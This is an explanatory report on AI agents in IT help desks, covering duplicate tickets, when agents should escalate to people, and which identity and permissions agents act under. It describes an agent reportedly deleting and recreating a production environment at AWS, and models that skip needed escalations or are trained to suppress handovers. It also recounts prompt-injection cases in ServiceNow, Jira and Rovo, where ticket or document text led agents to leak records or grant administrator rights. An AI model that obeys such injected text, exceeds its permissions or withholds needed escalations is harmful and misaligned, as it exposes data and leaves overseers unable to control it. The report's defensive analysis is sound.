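Email programs have long had the same problem with automatic replies that answer each other. The usual remedy is a hidden header that marks a message as automatic, so that other programs don't reply to it. Tickets need a similar mark. Zendesk offers some protection, because its ticket triggers cannot act on a ticket while an AI agent is handling it. The software could also record how many automatic steps led to each ticket and be blocked from opening another after, say, two.

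### Remedies

The simplest way to prevent duplicates is to have the agent search the open tickets first and add a comment if it finds the same problem. For alarms, an exact match on the machine and the failed check is usually enough, but free text needs a measure of similarity. To keep near-copies of training questions out of their test, Barezi and colleagues converted each question into a list of numbers and dropped any test question whose similarity to a training question reached 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. If a help desk sets its threshold too high, it will let duplicates through, but a threshold that is too low will hide new faults in old tickets, so linking two similar tickets is safer than deleting one.

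A ticket form can also require evidence. Security reports to Linux must now include the exact versions affected, the impact, what triggers the bug, and a reproducer, meaning code that makes the bug happen (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). A maintainer can run the reproducer, which would expose an invented crash. But a reproducer proves only that something happens, and a person still has to judge whether it matters. Anthropic's 45 findings came with reproducers, but the curl team decided that 40 were not vulnerabilities.

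Labels that mark machine authorship work best when software applies them, as Zendesk's does. curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. By October 2026, even honest answers would not have helped, because AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports, as Stenberg notes in *Tag Archives*. Inside a company, the ticketing system can set the label from the agent's credential, so the agent cannot leave it out.

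Volume caps limit how much any one author can add. In October, curl cut the number of proposed code changes that a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. This encourages people to finish one change properly before starting the next. GitHub offers a cap on the issues that an agent can create. However, a cap per account does little against hundreds of strangers who each send one report, and LWN points out that a banned reporter can open a new account. Tickets over the cap should wait in a queue, because discarding them might lose the one serious ticket.

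curl has such a queue. Each report of a possible vulnerability gets the label "vuln:ASSESS" and keeps it until the maintainers decide whether the problem is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Since 26 October, reports of Low or Medium severity have gone straight to the public tracker, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Linux handles fixes for AI-found bugs in public for a different reason. Its maintainers have noticed that several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day, so secrecy would protect nobody. In the week that *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 covers, curl received only eight reports, none of them a vulnerability, but one quieter week doesn't show that the policy caused the drop.

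The project had already tried something more drastic when it accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers recovered their energy and no emergency arose, although he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The reports came back afterwards. A help desk can't shut out its customers for a month, but it could stop its agents from opening tickets for a week, log the tickets they would have opened, and see how many anyone missed.

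## Escalation: when the agent hands a case to a person

An agent has to resolve each ticket or pass it on. If it passes on too many, it wastes the staff time it was supposed to save, and if it passes on too few, it makes mistakes that a person would have caught. "Escalation" covers several operations, and mistakes in each harm different people.

| Operation | Harm if it is needless | Harm if the agent withholds it |
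|---|---|---|
| Handover: the agent stops and a person takes the case | A technician spends time on a case the agent could have resolved, and the customer waits for him | The agent makes a wrong change, or keeps the customer talking without result |
| Moving the ticket to a more expert team | Specialists lose time, and the ticket may wait in their queue only to come back | The agent or first-level staff try fixes that cannot work |
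| Raising the priority | Every ticket behind it waits longer | A serious fault waits its turn |
| Waking the engineer on call | Someone loses sleep and may respond more slowly to the next alarm | An outage lasts until morning |

An agent can hand a ticket to a person, raise its priority or page an engineer, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might hand a payroll ticket to a technician but leave the priority at Normal because the employee can wait until the afternoon. Raising the priority is probably the easiest to overuse, because the agent is talking to the customer who benefits and not to the customers who will wait longer as a result. Unnecessary pages are easier to notice because the engineer who was woken will complain the next morning.

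An agent that hands a ticket to experts also has to choose the right ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about a suspicious payment and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. In about 3,000 tests with simulated customers, the best model was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's older phone menu. The paper gives no absolute accuracy, so it is unclear how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

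### When a handover is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong, *q* the chance that the person does, *E* the cost of an error and *H* the cost of having a person handle the case. If the agent acts, the expected cost is *pE*. If it hands the case over, the company pays *H* for certain and still risks the person's error, so the expected cost is *H* + *qE*. The agent should escalate when

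*H* + *qE* < *pE*, which is the same as (*p* − *q*)*E* > *H*, or *p* > *q* + *H*/*E*.

Suppose that people err in 1% of cases and their time costs €8 per case. If a mistake in unlocking an account costs €20, the threshold is 1% + 8/20, or 41%. A handover saves money only if the agent's error rate is above that. If a mistake with payroll access costs €5,000, the threshold is 1% + 8/5,000, or 1.16%.

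An agent that makes mistakes in 2% of each kind of case should therefore unlock accounts itself and hand over requests for payroll access. Unlocking an account costs €0.40 on average when the agent acts and €8.20 when it hands the case over. A payroll access request costs €100 when the agent acts and €58 when it hands the case over.

The threshold never falls below *q*, however large *E* becomes. If the technician errs as often as the agent, handing him the case wastes money even when the stakes are enormous, and the case needs someone better qualified. If a technician errs in 5% of cases and costs €8, while a payroll specialist errs in 1% and costs €40, the specialist is worth the extra €32 whenever an error costs more than €800.

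DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version of this rule for a person who never makes mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives it for a helper that can make mistakes, in his case a stronger model, and also considers when the agent should ask. An agent that waits for more evidence may find that it doesn't need help. If a quick check of the staff directory would confirm that the employee has changed departments, the payroll agent should check before deciding whether to escalate.

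### Misjudged risks and uncounted costs

Applying the rule requires a value of *p* for each ticket, but models estimate their own accuracy badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions with recorded human answers, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was.

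The models also had different thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to escalate once the prompt put its expected accuracy above about 53%. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, the threshold was 91%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told GPT-5-mini that an error counted four times as heavily as an escalation and let it reason for longer, which raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. These tests used yes-or-no predictions and often stated the expected accuracy, so a service agent in a long conversation has a harder job.

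Misjudging the error rate matters most when the true rate is near the threshold. If an agent estimates its error rate at 0.5% when the true rate is 2%, it will still be right to unlock accounts on its own. With payroll access, however, it will act when it should hand the case to a person, at an extra cost of €42 per case. Such a low error rate is also hard to establish from experience, because a company would need about 260 payroll changes in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.16%.

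An attacker can also influence the estimate by writing in the ticket that the change is routine and that the manager has already approved it by phone. If the model treats this as true, it will report a low *p*, and under the rule the agent will act. It is safer for ordinary software to take *E* from the requested operation and *p* from past errors on that operation, because the ticket's writer controls neither.

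Choosing *E* means deciding whose losses to count. Suppose a wrongly refused unlock costs the company €20 but makes the customer miss the deadline for a €380 refund. Counting both losses lowers the threshold from 41% to 3%. Needless handovers also do uncounted harm, such as making a customer wait overnight for an answer the agent already had, or making reviewers less attentive by sending them too many cases.

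### What should trigger an escalation

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, measured both missed and needless escalations. They wrote 40 scenarios, including patients' messages to a clinic and calls to a nurse line, and made ten versions of each. In some versions a fact was missing, two sources disagreed, or a danger sign arrived after the request. The model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. One researcher labelled 100 of the 320 test cases as calling for escalation, and no clinician checked the labels.

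The five models were told to look for danger signs and warned that missing an escalation was worse than making a needless one. Each still missed between 32 and 97 of the 100 required escalations, and escalated at most four of the other 220 cases. They often named the danger in their stated reason but chose a milder action. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, asked for clarification in 70 of the 100 cases and escalated only ten. All five were small models, and the largest missed the fewest, so the leading models would probably do much better. But *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that they lack information, found no model that both asked when it needed help and avoided needless questions.

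**Model confidence** was nearly useless as a trigger for escalation in the healthcare test. The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and barely changed when they were wrong. A rule that escalated on low confidence alone changed none of the decisions, even after Zheng and colleagues tuned it.

A separate model can judge an agent's actions better than the agent itself can. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent at T-Tech that at first only proposed actions, which staff accepted or corrected. A second model, trained on those decisions, now scores each message or other critical action, and the software passes control to a person when the score is too low. This worked somewhat better than relying on the agent's own confidence, with precision 3.84% higher.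 In production, the agent completed 45% of sessions alone, and staff time per customer fell by 39% with no significant change in correctness. The training data was noisy, because 37.2% of the rejections reflected personal preferences or optional steps.

**Fixed rules** had a larger effect in the healthcare test. Zheng and colleagues added a scoring system that combined confidence with searches for phrases about symptoms, contradictions and missing facts. It cut missed escalations to between 12 and 24. For the largest model, it prevented eight missed escalations and caused 12 needless ones, which is worthwhile if a miss does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless escalation. When the team reworded 30 of the phrases to avoid the search patterns, the rules caught none.

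An escalation rule based on the type of action, such as handing over every change to a payroll role, works however the customer words the ticket because it depends only on the tool call. It also hands over the easy cases, which is acceptable when the threshold is as low as 1.16%. It will miss a danger that doesn't lead to a tool call, such as when a customer mentions that a stranger is telling her what to type.

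Software can also check whether the agent has the evidence it needs. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested a credit-checking system on 3,582 cases in which a required data source had not replied, so the correct action was to escalate. A version that ignored missing replies made a decision instead of escalating in 55.1% of these cases. A version with an added layer for judging and recovering evidence made that error in 6.5%.

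**A customer's request** for a person is the simplest trigger, but people disagree about when to honour it. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an angry airline customer demands compensation that the rules forbid, then asks for a supervisor. The agent knows the rules but transfers him anyway, and *XYEval* treats this as a failure. T-Tech accepts an explicit request as a valid reason for a handover. The transfer is useful if the supervisor can offer something that the agent can't. Otherwise, it takes some staff time, which is still much cheaper than the agent granting the compensation.

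**Repeated failure** can reveal a problem that no single message shows. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) counts clarifications and requests for a person, and resets the counts when the subject changes. The model can propose a handover, but a fixed policy determines whether it happens. **Deadlines** catch cases that the other triggers miss. If a customer has been promised an answer within two hours and a technician needs 30 minutes, the agent must hand over by the 90-minute mark, even if the conversation seems to be going well. Zendesk would need a separate timer for this, because its SLA rules don't apply to tickets that an AI agent is handling.

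### Handovers that come too late

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on its shopping site Taobao. Of 647 customer-service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard chats. These workers could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring program called them in when a request exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer became frustrated. The researchers matched the agent's 11,069 chats with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish.

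| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program detected a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
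| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the program called workers in because of frustration, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other handovers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to these handovers coming late in the chat, when workers may have felt they could no longer help much.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because Alibaba randomised the workers and not the kinds of handover. A customer who lost patience with the agent might have lost patience with a person too, while many of the matched chats presumably involved calm customers. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid workers by volume for these chats whether or not they had to step in, so a worker who took over early spent more time for no extra pay.

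The last row shows that customers whom the agent served alone were less satisfied but no more likely to come back with the same problem, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean the agent should have escalated the case.

### What a usable handover contains

A technician who receives only the words "escalated by AI" has to start the case again, which raises *H*. If *H* doubles to €16, the threshold for escalating an account unlock rises from 41% to 81%, so a bad handover makes even justified escalations look too expensive.

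*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five parts of a minimal handover. For the payroll ticket, they might look like this:

- **The original request, word for word:** the employee's own description of the fault.
- **Progress:** her account is active, the payroll rights are missing, and the agent has changed nothing.
- **The reason for escalating:** the agent may not assign payroll roles.
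- **The saved state of the work:** enough for the agent to continue after a decision without repeating its checks.
- **A suggested next step, marked as a suggestion:** ask her new manager whether she needs the Payroll Clerk role.

It would also help to include anything the agent has promised her. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has the agent choose its reason for escalating from categories such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority, so that managers can count escalations by reason. When a person hands over work at the end of a shift, the protocol changes the owner only after the recipient accepts. Requiring the same acceptance when an agent escalates would prevent the ownerless tickets that can follow an escalation at Boston University. If the agent needs only one fact, it can ask a person for it and keep the case.

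The recipient must also be able to check what the agent wrote. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts fault reports for telecom tickets. Its agents produce bounded outputs for later verification rather than one free-form narrative.

1. Three agents search about 130,000 past tickets, the equipment's logs and the technical documentation.
2. A model extracts five to ten claims from each agent's output and quotes the passage that supports each claim.
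3. Software checks that at least 60% of the words in each quotation appear in that output. The system then marks the evidence as verified or unverified.
4. The report presents verified claims as facts and words the others more cautiously.

"Verified" is too strong a word for this check, which shows only that the quotation came from an agent's output. The agent may have misread the log. A handover would be easier to check if each claim linked to the original log line.

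Javaji and colleagues tested the system on 987 real tickets and had a language model compare its reports with the engineers' analyses. The reports averaged 4.94 out of 5 for clarity but only 2.63 for accuracy. About 60% identified at least the right area of the fault, including 11.7% that gave the exact or nearly exact cause. For hardware faults, only 32.2% identified at least the right area, partly because the system had no access to hardware test data. A technician therefore can't judge a diagnosis by how well it reads, so a handover should keep the evidence separate from the agent's theory.

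### Rewarding a low handover rate

Companies often judge an agent by how many cases it closes without a person. This penalises every handover, so it can prevent necessary ones. Suppose a supplier earns a €100 bonus for each payroll ticket its agent closes alone. If the supplier tunes the agent to count the lost bonus as a cost of handover, the error rate above which the agent escalates rises from 1.16% to 3.16%. An agent that errs in 3% of cases will then act alone, at an expected error cost of €150 per ticket, although a handover would have cost €58.

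Training can build in the same bias. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes another T-Tech agent, which answers questions about a referral programme and cannot change records. During its training, a handover earned credit only if the customer's latest message matched a pattern for requesting a person, or if the case seemed to need no customer data or documentation. It earned less if another attempt at the same conversation had produced a better written answer. The agent could therefore earn nothing for handing over a genuine dispute if the customer had not used the expected words.

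In a test on 500 conversations that the old bot had left to staff, the agent answered 88.9% in writing, compared with 60.2% for a version trained to imitate a stronger model. But it met the customer's need in 71.5% of cases, compared with 80.4% for the other version. That measure counts ignored requests for a person along with other faults, so the lower rate is consistent with suppressed handovers but doesn't establish them.

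The live results were better. In an eight-day randomised test, 80.8% of the agent's conversations closed without staff, compared with 63.3% of the old bot's. Because a closed conversation is not necessarily resolved, Stoianov and colleagues also tracked customers who returned within 48 hours. That share was 28.9% with the agent and 34.1% with the old bot. Experts reviewed 722 segments and found critical errors in 0.7%. The agent seems to have reduced handovers without making the service worse, although these figures don't show whether customers gave up.

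Some definitions of success even include sessions where the customer gave up. In the other T-Tech system, Borovkov and colleagues count a session as automated if the customer doesn't answer before a time limit, and treat any later message as a new session. To guard against this problem, they had staff grade the outcomes without knowing which system had produced them.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) argues that a high handover rate does not necessarily mean the AI has failed. It may instead point to missing tools or unclear policies. An agent with a low rate may still be keeping tickets that need a person. If 100 of 1,000 tickets need a person, one agent may hand over exactly those 100, while another hands over 60 of them and 40 that it could have resolved. Both have a rate of 10%, but the second has missed 40 cases. To find such cases, someone has to recheck a random sample of the tickets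 that the agent kept.

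## Whose authority the agent acts on

When an agent keeps the payroll ticket and tries to restore the employee's access itself, the result depends on the permissions of the account that makes the tool call. That account may belong to the person who started the agent, be shared by several programs, or belong to the agent alone. The choice of account affects how much damage a mistaken or manipulated agent can do and whether anyone can later find out who was responsible.

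### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name appears on a change | How the company withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed rights: the agent acts as the user who invoked it | Everything that user can reach, so the same agent can do more for some people than for others | The user's | It disconnects the agent from the user's account. Removing the user's rights would stop her own work too |
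| Shared service account | Whatever the account can reach, whoever is asking | The account's, which doesn't identify the person or program behind the change | It revokes the account's token, which cuts off everything that uses it |
| Separate identity | What an administrator has granted to this agent | The agent's, so the software must record separately who asked | It disables one account, and people and other agents keep theirs |

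Delegated authority means the rights that an agent exercises on behalf of a particular user. In the simplest form, the agent gets all of the user's permissions. Atlassian does this by default for outside AI tools that connect to its MCP server. Once the user agrees on a consent screen, the tool can reach whatever her existing permissions cover. Sanchan Saxena, a head of product at Atlassian, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that if he has no access to the company's financials, the agent has none either. By the same rule, a finance director's agent can read all the financials, even if he has only asked it to sort tickets.

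An agent that borrows a user's access loses it when the company disables that user's account, which is convenient when somebody leaves. Removing the agent while keeping the user can be harder. Administrators can block outside AI tools in Atlassian, but the setting allows or blocks Atlassian's list of supported partners as a whole.

Administrators can permit API tokens for tools that run with nobody present to click through a consent screen. Atlassian warns that calls may then run under a service account and that its log may not show which people used the tool. If five technicians use an agent through one token and it closes the wrong ticket for one of them, the log contains the same account name for all five. If the company revokes the token, all five lose the agent.

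Shared accounts are less of a problem for fixed rules than for agents. According to Atlassian's *Automation basics*, a rule in its ticketing product, Jira, acts by default as a "user" called Automation for Jira. An administrator who finds that name in a ticket's history can look up the rule and read what it does. With an agent, she would also need to know what somebody asked it and what it had read.

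When an agent acts with a user's permissions, the ticket history may not show that the agent was involved. According to a request in Atlassian's public issue tracker, when a user asks Rovo, the company's AI assistant, to change a field, Jira's history shows the change as the user's own. The proposed fix is an entry saying that the agent made the change "on behalf of" the user. Heilmann (2026), a volunteer expert on Atlassian's forum, confirmed in March that changes made from a chat appear under the current user's name. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents running tools under the logged-in user's identity as an aid to accountability. This identifies the person who started the agent, but a colleague cannot tell from the name alone whether that person or an agent made the change.

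ServiceNow agents can run under a borrowed identity or a separate one. By default, they run as a "dynamic user", taking on the roles of whoever invokes them. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes the alternative, an "AI user", which is an account whose roles stay the same whoever starts the agent. An AI user gives an agent its own identity only if no other agent uses it. If an administrator assigns one AI user to ten agents, it is a shared service account.

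One run can also involve more than one identity. Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* describes an agent that correctly left out pages a user was not allowed to view when she talked to it in a chat, but did not apply those restrictions when a service-desk rule started it. The customer had set the rule to act as the user who triggered it. According to the report, that setting probably covered changes to Jira tickets, while the search for pages ran under a service account with broader access. A company therefore has to check the identity behind each tool to know what an agent can reach.

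### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it the right to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

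No single check had malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using. He considered having it refuse a list of file names, but somebody would have had to update the list for every new sensitive file, and some customers had good reasons to write in that directory. Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to replace names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file, so he could not have passed one to the compiler.

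A related problem arises when an agent reads tickets. Suppose a contractor opens a ticket and an administrator asks an agent to categorize it. The table compares an agent that uses the administrator's permissions with one that uses its own account, which has limited permissions.

| Right | Contractor | Administrator | Agent with her rights | Agent with its own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
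| Read other people's tickets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set a ticket's category | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the text of any ticket | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assign roles to users | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the contractor's ticket contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the ticketing system checks the resulting tool calls against the rights of the agent's account. If the agent has the administrator's rights, every call in the table passes. The system does not check whether the contractor could have made the call himself, although his text caused it. In effect, he gains the rights that the agent has and he lacks, which number four if the agent borrows the administrator's rights and two if it has its own account.

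The two remaining rights are also much less useful to the contractor. The agent could read a confidential ticket, but it could pass on the contents only through the category field, which would reveal almost nothing. That protection disappears if the company later lets the agent write comments that the contractor can see. The agent still needs at least one right that the contractor lacks, because it could not categorise his ticket with his rights alone.

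Tymshare's remedy of choosing an authority for each step would be hard to apply to a language model. It depended on ordinary code, which a programmer can write to use one authority for statistics and another for a customer's file. A language model may mistake the contractor's text for the administrator's request, so software outside the model has to decide which authority applies. OpenAI advises businesses to prevent untrusted material from authorising consequential actions on its own. For the payroll ticket, the agent could read the role the employee wants from the text, but it would have to confirm her manager's consent in an approval record that she cannot edit.

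An agent with a separate identity can also become a confused deputy. ServiceNow recommends an AI user when an agent needs rights that the invoking user lacks, and a run then succeeds even if a user with few rights starts it. Help desks often exist to provide this kind of help, such as unlocking the account of an employee who has no right to unlock accounts. But that employee can also ask the agent to unlock a colleague's account, and he needs no hidden instructions to do so. An agent with elevated rights of its own is dangerous when almost anyone can invoke it, while one that borrows its user's rights is most dangerous when that user is powerful.

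ServiceNow uses access control lists to control who can start an agent. The lists name the roles a user must have, and ServiceNow says new installations deny access until an administrator grants it. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* stresses that these lists do not limit what an agent does, although users often assume they do.

The identity can also change along a chain of agents. If an employee starts a workflow that runs as an AI user, ServiceNow checks the employee's roles only at the start. It then checks the next agent's access list against the AI user's roles. When a workflow starts automatically, for example because a new ticket has arrived, the agent runs in what ServiceNow calls a system session, and the only person involved may be the one who wrote the ticket.

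### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow's AI product was called Now Assist until the company combined it with other tools as ServiceNow Otto, which ServiceNow (2026) announced in May. Under the product's agent discovery feature, if an agent cannot complete a request alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another agent that can, even if nobody has put the two in the same workflow.

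AppOmni, a company that sells security tools for business software, lists three conditions for this. The language model must support discovery, both agents must belong to the same team, and the second agent must be marked as discoverable. When Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, examined Now Assist in 2025, all three held by default. Both available models supported discovery. When an administrator published agents to the same channel, such as the default chat assistant, Now Assist automatically put them in one team and marked each as discoverable.

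To change a record, an agent needs a tool that can make the change and an account with the right to make it. Through discovery, an agent can use the tools of its whole team, and through borrowed identity, it has the rights of the user who runs it. An agent that can only read and summarise tickets is fairly harmless by itself, even when an administrator runs it, but not when its team includes an agent that can edit records.

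Costello tested this with two agents that ServiceNow supplies, one that categorises incidents and one that reads, creates and updates records. Only an administrator could start either agent. He created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. When the administrator used the first agent on this user's ticket, text in the ticket led it to recruit the second agent, and the contents of a restricted ticket ended up where the user could read them. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role or emailed the contents of records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

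The access control list did not help, because it only determined who could start the agents, and the user never started one. Like anyone who can open a ticket, he could write text that an agent would later read.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that the company called it an intentional design choice. Costello partly agreed, and The Hacker News quotes him as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings, which he found alarming.

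ServiceNow's position has some merit, since software normally runs with the rights of the person who uses it, and customers could have changed all the settings. But an administrator who asks for a ticket's category has not asked for changes to other records, and AppOmni says that customers often didn't realise their agents shared a team. Clearer documentation helps, but a safer default would protect customers who don't read it.

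A researcher demonstrated the behaviour in their own installation, so the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents and their safety practices hosted at MIT, lists it as research on a risk and not as an incident. AppOmni has an interest in the subject because it sells a product that detects such behaviour. The technical account is still credible, since ServiceNow's reply disputed only whether the behaviour was a fault.

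AppOmni recommends four precautions:

- **Supervise powerful tools.** In ServiceNow, a tool can be supervised or can run autonomously, without approval. AppOmni advises supervision for every tool that changes records or sends email. An administrator who has asked for a category and then has to approve an edit to a different ticket has a good reason to be suspicious.
- **Leave the autonomous override off.** One system property makes an agent with at least one autonomous tool run all its tools autonomously. An agent with 19 supervised tools and one autonomous tool would then run all 20 without asking. The property is off by default.
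- **Separate the teams.** Each team should contain only the agents that one task requires, so that an agent that reads outsiders' tickets cannot recruit one that edits records.
- **Compare actions with the task.** If the task was to categorise a ticket and the agent assigned a role, somebody should investigate.

Of these safeguards, separate teams of agents need the least attention once they are set up. Supervision depends on the approver reading each request, and monitoring may detect a leak only after the data has gone. Separate teams limit the effects of a prompt injection to what the agents in one team can do, though they don't prevent the injection itself.

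ServiceNow has since kept the override off by default. Its current reference page also lists a property for agent discovery in the chat assistant, which by default the software uses automatically when it determines that discovery is needed. Setting this property to "NEVER" stops the assistant from using any agents, so it cannot block only the risky ones. According to ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, administrators still choose supervision for each tool separately. They therefore have to recognise which tools are dangerous when they add them.

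Chen, who works at ServiceNow, explains that administrators must now decide who can use an agent and which identity it runs as before they can save its settings. They can also limit the roles an agent borrows from a user to an approved list. Without such a list, the agent inherits all the roles of the user who triggered it, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*.

AppOmni also found a flaw that ServiceNow did treat as a bug, which could have let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. On 30 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts, and according to The Hacker News (2026) it also gave patches to customers who run their own. CyberScoop reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A patch could fix this flaw because the software was wrong about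 who was asking, but a better login check would not have helped in the discovery case, where the software correctly identified the administrator.

### Jira Service Management

Cato Networks (2025), a security company, demonstrated a confused deputy in Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, in the work that Willison summarised. An outsider could submit a ticket but had no access to Atlassian's MCP server or to internal company data. A support engineer had access to both and used an AI tool to process the ticket. The tool acted with the engineer's rights, and internal data ended up in the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

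Willison attributes the danger to the tool's combined ability to read private data, take in text from outsiders, and publish replies that they would see. He recommends that a person confirm any reply an attacker could read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, Cato advised blocking MCP calls that create, add or edit anything, or at least raising an alert.

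Atlassian now makes the first of these possible by letting administrators allow or block reading, writing and searching through the MCP server, separately for each application. Changes take effect immediately. A company that blocks writing in Jira prevents an agent from using the server to write back to the outsider's ticket. It also stops its own staff from using outside AI tools to update tickets, because the setting applies to the whole organisation. Administrators should also look at the option that automatically extends an allowed permission to future additions, because these become available without review.

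A tool connected to Atlassian still acts with the rights of the user who connected it. In a separate note to customers, Atlassian describes models as "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and advises giving them minimal access and having a person approve any change to data. The company with the payroll ticket would have to set up both safeguards itself.

Atlassian's newer help-desk agent, Request Resolver, has a supervised mode. According to Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver*, the agent proposes a plan, waits for a team member to start it, and then carries out the steps in order. In ServiceNow, by contrast, a person approves a call to a particular tool. Someone who approves a plan can see how the steps fit together, but has to judge them before the agent has read everything it will encounter while carrying them out.

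Atlassian had another problem in August 2026 with Rovo, its assistant, acting on a user's rights. The Hacker News reported that the security company PromptArmor had used instructions hidden in a document to make Rovo pass on tickets and internal pages that the signed-in user could read. The data left through a web request, so a ban on editing tickets would not have stopped it. Atlassian had fixed a different Rovo flaw, involving links, on its own servers in July, but The Hacker News says that customers have to address the document problem by limiting which applications and groups can use Rovo. This reduces the number of people whose rights an attacker could exploit, but Rovo still has all the rights of each remaining user.

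### The AWS outage

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 involved excessive permissions but no attacker. Amazon confirms that the outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It attributes the outage to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that was broader than it should have been. Amazon calls this user error and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

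The Financial Times reported a larger role for the AI. According to a Reuters summary on WIXX, the newspaper said that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and that they were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

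The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. In a copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees say that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An agent given the engineer's permissions would have had those broader permissions too. Amazon is right that the role would have allowed a person to delete the environment, but this does not establish that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to do so.

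The employees also said that the changes would normally have needed a second person's approval, but that nobody required it in this case. Such a rule is easy to defeat when an agent acts under an engineer's name. If the engineer approves the agent's proposal, the system may record an approved change although only one person has looked at it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. For that rule to work, the software must distinguish people from agents and count only the people.

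### Recording both the agent and the user

A company can combine the agent's identity with the user's. *Agent identity*, from the documentation of the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, describes sessions that carry both. The log attributes an action to a type of agent and, if the agent is working for a user, to that user as well. An administrator can also restrict the agent to part of what the user may do. An action then succeeds only if both the user's rights and the agent's limits allow it. When the administrator in the earlier example asks the agent for a category, it cannot assign roles, although she can. When a first-level technician uses the same agent, it cannot open payroll tickets that he is not allowed to read.

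Atlassian appears to be moving towards separate identities for agents. Its *Enable Jira MCP tool access for Rovo Dev in Jira Automation* mentions planned "Agent Accounts", which would give an agent its own identity and permissions. This would make the agent visible in a ticket's history, but the history would also need to show the person who asked it to act.

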